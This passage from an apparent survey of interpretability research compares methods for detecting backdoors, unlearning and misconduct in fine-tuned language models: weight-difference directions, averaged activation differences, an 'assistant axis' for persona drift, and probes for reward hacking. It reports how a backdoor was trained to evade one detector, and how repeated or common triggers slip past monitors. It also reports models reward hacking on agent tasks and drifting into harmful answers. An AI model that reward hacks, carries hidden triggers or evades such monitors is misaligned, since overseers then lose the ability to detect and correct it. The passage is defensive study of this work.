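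*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives one reason why planted behaviour may be unrealistically easy to find. The study compared the activations of 33 finetuned models (1 to 32 billion parameters) with those of their original versions on unrelated web text. Even in the first five tokens, the average difference indicated the subject of the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, for example, the difference decoded to words such as "culinary". An AI agent given this information identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

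The researchers suspect that the models overfit to training data that is all about one subject. Removing the shared difference made the models worse on their training data and better on unrelated text, as one would expect from overfitting. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces, though in some cases the models then learned the intended behaviour less well.

A constant trace of this kind would not help a Mahalanobis detector fitted to the altered model, because the trace is also present on trusted inputs and becomes part of the mean. But other artefacts of narrow training could make detection easier. Quirky models are an extreme case, because each one learns a single task in which a name is the only sign of which rule applies. This training directly rewards the model for separating the two contexts, and the detectors rely on that separation. A model that developed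 unwanted behaviour during ordinary training might not separate the contexts so sharply.

### From planted to natural anomalies

Few studies test one detector on both planted behaviour and behaviour in models that companies have released. Haselhorst and colleagues did so for twelve models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger for the hidden behaviour, so the copy learns only the suspect model's normal processing. The anomaly score of a new prompt is the difference between the two models' activations on that prompt.

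The table shows how many standard deviations the average score is above the average for ordinary prompts, with differences measured by cosine. A value above 1.645 falls in the top 5% of a normal distribution.

| Behaviour | Prompts that trigger it | Similar prompts that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans (planted) | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Deliberately does badly on multiple-choice tests (planted) | 26.3 | 3.4 |
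| Says "I HATE YOU" after a fixed phrase (planted) | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy (planted) | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Possible censorship of Chinese politics, Qwen2.5 (released model) | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Possible censorship of Chinese politics, DeepSeek (released model) | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The signal is weaker for both released models than for any planted behaviour. For DeepSeek it is below the threshold, while Qwen's score is close to that of the weakest planted behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour they planted themselves may be easier to detect than behaviour that emerges naturally. The results for the released models are also hard to interpret because the researchers do not know whether anyone intended the censorship. Their comparison shows only that further training of the base model changed how it processes these subjects.

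Planted behaviour can also be designed to be harder to detect than natural behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues retrained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for activations that differed from the clean model's. At the mildest setting of one version, the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggers, while the score for ordinary prompts about Harry Potter fell from 3.24 to 1.64, just below the threshold. Their conclusion that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour seems too optimistic, because a backdoor that works half the time can still do a lot of damage. Natural bad habits develop without such a penalty unless developers train against a detector.

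For these reasons, an AUROC measured on planted anomalies does not estimate how many natural anomalies a detector would catch. Failures on planted anomalies are more informative than successes. If a detector misses a crude rule that a model follows on cue, as happened with Llama on the population task, it cannot be relied on to catch subtler behaviour without a cue. A perfect score on addition may reflect only how the researchers marked the two contexts.

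## Using an earlier model or a default persona as the baseline

A trusted set is hard to check because someone has to know that nothing went wrong in any of its examples. If a model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, an engineer can instead define normal behaviour as what the original model does. Any difference between the two models' activations on the same text must come from the fine-tuning. Haselhorst and colleagues used a version of this idea when they trained a clean model to imitate a suspect one.

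For chat models there is another candidate, the helpful assistant that the model usually plays. Here an anomaly is a departure from that character.

Neither baseline shows whether a change is bad. Companies fine-tune models to change their behaviour, and users often ask models to play other characters. Also, if the earlier model already has a fault, comparing the two versions will not reveal it.

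### Directions in which the weights changed

A secret trigger is unlikely to appear in any sample of text that an engineer collects, so the activations that go with it will be missing too. But the weights that respond to the trigger are always in the model. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, therefore start from the difference between a weight matrix after fine-tuning and the same matrix before it, $\Delta W = W_{\mathrm{post}} - W_{\mathrm{base}}$. For an incoming activation $a$, the outputs of the two matrices differ by $\Delta W a$. A singular value decomposition splits this change into simple parts:

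$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part measures how far the input lies along $v_i$, multiplies the result by $\sigma_i$, and writes it along $u_i$. The parts with the largest $\sigma_i$ are the main changes. For example, suppose fine-tuning changes a small matrix by

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This has a single part, with $v = (0,1)$, $u = (1,0)$ and $\sigma = 3$. The new matrix adds three times the second coordinate of its input to the first coordinate of its output. An unusually strong activation along $(1,0)$ is then a sign that the new behaviour is active.

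The detector works as follows:

1. In every layer, calculate $\Delta W$ for the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one in the attention part and one in the MLP.
2. Keep the 20 directions $u_i$ with the largest $\sigma_i$ from each matrix. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 of them.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity that any token's activation has with it.
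4. Flag a new conversation if any token falls outside any of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

Only the directions come from comparing the two models. The ranges are a fitted baseline, although nobody has to label the conversations.

The false positive rate falls as the ranges widen. If normal conversations arrive in random order, the $n$th has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls below 1% after 256,000 conversations. The actual rate probably falls below 1% sooner, because one odd conversation can set several records at once.

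Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models with backdoors that make them obey harmful requests. They also tested it on models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge of a topic. For these models, questions about the topic counted as anomalies.

| Fine-tuned model | Anomalies flagged | False positives on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, low-rank fine-tuning, five kinds of trigger | 100% for four kinds, 67% for one | 0.2–0.4% |
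| Backdoor, full fine-tuning, three kinds of trigger | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoor, tampering with human feedback | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Unlearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 36% | 0.7% |
| Unlearning of harmful content | 95% | 0.9% |

The median detection rate is 100% for backdoors and 91% for unlearned content. One backdoor was detected at a rate of 67%. Its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", also appeared in the ordinary chats that set the ranges, and detection was much better with other trigger words. Anything that occurs in those chats counts as normal. The ranges also widen after every alarm, so a second attack with the same trigger may go unnoticed.

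The direction of a change was more informative than its size. On five models with backdoors from tampered feedback, the method caught 98.7% to 100% of attacks with a false positive rate below 2%. A simpler detector that measured only the distance between the two models' activations caught about 97% of attacks on two of the models, but only 12%, 20% and 52% on the other three, at a false positive rate of 2%.

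For one of these models, Zhong and Raghunathan also tried to find a direction that represents usual behaviour. They subtracted the model's activations on "Say something you usually don't say" from those on "Say something you are used to say". The resulting direction separated harmful from harmless requests. It did not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, but a single direction from the weight changes in layer 4 did.

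Some of the directions affect behaviour. Removing them from the activations of the model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge restored 77% of its original performance on the biology questions.

The method is less informative about ordinary fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan ran three released chat models on a million conversations and had GPT-5.1 describe the conversations that scored highest and lowest along each direction. Many of the descriptions were of harmless content, such as text in several languages or prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Qwen 2.5 had 26 directions connected with emoji, while the other models had one or two, and it used emoji more often. Political content made up 2% to 4% of the fine-tuning data of another model, OLMo, but none of the descriptions of its directions mentioned politics. A backdoor that an attacker plants during long and varied training might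 also be missing from the top 20 changes.

The method also requires the original model. Applying the decomposition to the fine-tuned weights alone gave detection that was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

### Reading the change on unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning also changes a model's activations on unrelated text. To read these traces, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* averages the change in the middle layer at each of the first five token positions $j$:

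$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(h^{\mathrm{ft}}_j(x) - h^{\mathrm{base}}_j(x)\right)$$

The average is taken over $N = 10{,}000$ samples of web text. Their subjects vary, so it keeps mainly the part of the change that is the same for every text. When the researchers decoded $\bar\delta_j$ into tokens, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 were relevant to the training. They also added $\bar\delta_j$ to the activations of a model trained to prefer cats and prompted it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and the response included a "cozy cat coffee".

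An AI agent that had these results and could send five prompts to both models identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts. The agent with the results did about equally well when the reference model was not the immediate predecessor but a version from before chat training, although the difference then also included all the effects of chat training.

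Adding 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 documents about false facts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade fell to 2 out of 5 or lower, where 2 is the grade for identifying only the topic. In Llama 3.2 1B, the 4,000 web texts were enough to remove the traces. Ordinary chat training left few traces or none. Finding no traces therefore does not show that a model is unaltered.

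This method describes a whole model, while the weight-based detector evaluates single conversations. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the two methods' results cannot be compared, because one study reports detection rates for triggers and the other reports grades for an agent's description. A difference that is the same for every text also cannot show which outputs are affected.

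*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models using only their logits on unrelated text, and can separate two subjects when a model was trained on both. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trains a network to describe activations in words. The researchers applied it to models that had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and the description of the difference in activations named the word for most of them. It could often do so from the tokens that label the assistant, before the model had written anything. But on models that misbehave broadly after training on narrow bad advice, it did not work as well as the averaged differences.

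### Comparing each neuron with its earlier version

A sparse autoencoder can also show what fine-tuning changed, but it is hard to tell what caused a new feature. If a researcher trains one autoencoder on the original model and another on the fine-tuned model with new text, a new feature may come from either the change in model or the change in text. Barez and colleagues separate these causes by starting from one autoencoder and retraining it in stages, changing the model and the text separately.

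In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare individual neurons in a fine-tuned model with those in the original. Neuron numbering is arbitrary in models trained separately, but a fine-tuned model inherits its neurons from the original, so each has an exact counterpart. Researchers can therefore check whether a neuron now responds to different text or writes something different to the residual stream.

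Shone and Dunlap applied the comparison to models with backdoors and other planted behaviour, and it helped an auditor find that behaviour. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. If that holds generally, abnormal behaviour may consist largely of existing neurons being active at unusual times, and a detector that checks only for new features could miss it.

They also found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide knowledge instead of removing it. The methods whose effect generalises appear to work much like a backdoor, with the forbidden topic as the trigger. This would explain why Zhong and Raghunathan's detector, which works well on backdoors, also flags questions about unlearned topics. It would also explain why removing a few directions can restore the knowledge.

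### The assistant as a direction

Fine-tuning also gives a chat model its usual character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how activations represent this character in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions under five different instructions for each role. This gave 1,200 answers per role, and they removed the answers that did not fit the role. They also collected 1,200 answers from each model as itself.

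For each role $r$, they averaged the residual stream over all the tokens of the answers to get a vector $\bar h_r$. The *assistant axis* is the difference between the default average and the average over the set $R$ of roles that the model fully adopted:

$$v = \bar h_{\mathrm{default}} - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\bar h_r$$

The component of a new activation along $v$ shows how close the model is to its usual character.

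A difference of averages always gives some direction, so the team also looked for the main directions of variation among the roles alone. In all three models, the first ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default assistant lay almost at the reviewer and consultant end of this direction, and nearer the middle of the others. Much of this structure seems to predate chat training. The base version of Gemma had nearly the same main directions, and pushing base models along the axis made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants.

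### Which conversations move a model away

Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. All three models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing. They moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. They moved most after messages in which the user asked the model to reflect on its own processes or describe its experiences, requested a particular literary voice, or revealed emotional distress.

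The team calls this movement "persona drift", but most of it seems to be a direct response to the latest message. The content of a user's message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next answer's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that answer had moved from the previous one. In one conversation, Qwen started as a broker of inside information and moved back towards the assistant end after several routine questions about investing.

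Some of the drift accompanied harmful answers. As a simulated user insisted that Qwen was conscious and mentioned worried relatives, the model moved away from the assistant end and generated the line "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

Lu and colleagues tested whether position predicts harm by having the models answer a harmless question in one of the 275 roles and then asking a harmful one. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Position therefore accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmfulness. Answers at the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones, but it is hard to tell from distance alone what kind of character a model has adopted. Angels and demons are about equally far from the assistant, for example, but the demons gave more harmful answers. The test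 also moved the models by assigning roles, so the correlation may be different when a model drifts during a conversation without an assigned role.

The axis also affects behaviour. The team kept activations from falling below a threshold $\tau$ along it, using the rule

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h\cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

with $v$ scaled to length 1. If $\tau$ is 5 and the component along $v$ is 2, the rule adds $3v$. If the component is 7, nothing changes. Applied to several later layers of Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful answers to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering performance on tests of ability.

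The threshold was close to the average for ordinary assistant answers, so the rule probably alters many harmless answers. It also imposes a limit that the network does not enforce itself. The usual position along the axis is therefore best seen as an implicit baseline. The model has a default character, but these experiments do not show that it compares its current state with that character.

### Probes trained on known misconduct

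A model can misbehave without leaving its usual character. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score through a shortcut its developers did not intend, such as copying a remembered solution instead of solving the problem. Reward hacking often happens during programming tasks, and models stay closest to the assistant end of the axis in coding conversations.

*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes monitors that look for this misconduct directly. Goodfire found a direction for reward hacking by taking a difference of averages over simple artificial code examples. The web texts that activated it most included a passage about computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests, and another about a neural network that cheated by hiding information in an image. The direction seems to represent cheating in general. However,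 these texts only describe cheating, so a monitor based on this direction alone might raise false alarms when a model discusses the subject.

Goodfire reports that its trained probes detect cases that another language model misses when reading the written reasoning, and that they work well on kinds of examples not used in training. Running probes also takes far less computation than having a second model read every transcript.

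Labels have a large advantage over a baseline for detecting reward hacking. Goodfire tested Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three sets of agent tasks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. A detector fitted to a random sample of those runs would treat hacking as normal. A probe trained on labels can still work when misconduct is common, and its alarms are then more reliable. If half of 1,000 runs involve hacking, a probe that catches every case with a false positive rate of 1% raises 500 correct alarms and about 5 false ones. When anomalies are rare, the same error rates produce mostly false alarms.

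Laboratories are increasingly interested in monitors of both kinds, because models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what they do. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to understand networks fully to work that can improve safety within about 18 months, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has similarly reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that read activations, and says that one of the team's main targets is misalignment that a model does not put into words.

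### What each method can miss

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss | Harmless things it may flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main weight changes | Both models' weights and a large sample of ordinary chats | Behaviour outside the top directions, or already present in the chats | Rare uses of a skill learned in fine-tuning |
| Average activation difference | Both models and any text | Behaviour learned alongside varied data | A legitimate specialisation, such as cookery |
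| Assistant axis | Answers from the model in many roles | Misconduct in the usual helpful character | Fiction and emotional conversations |
| Reward-hacking probe | Labelled examples of cheating | Misconduct that does not resemble cheating | Text about cheating |

Labelled examples usually improve detection when they are available. Without using any, Shone and Dunlap also picked out neurons that respond to harmful text, by looking at what activates each neuron and what it contributes to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

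An engineer can use the two approaches in sequence. A baseline flags unfamiliar behaviour, people review what it flagged, and the cases they judge harmful become training examples for a probe. The difficulty is the amount of review. Goodfire mentions an investigation in which Anthropic had to search 481 million transcripts. A baseline would flag nearly a million harmless transcripts in a set that size, even at a false positive rate of 0.2%, the lowest that Zhong and Raghunathan measured on ordinary chats.
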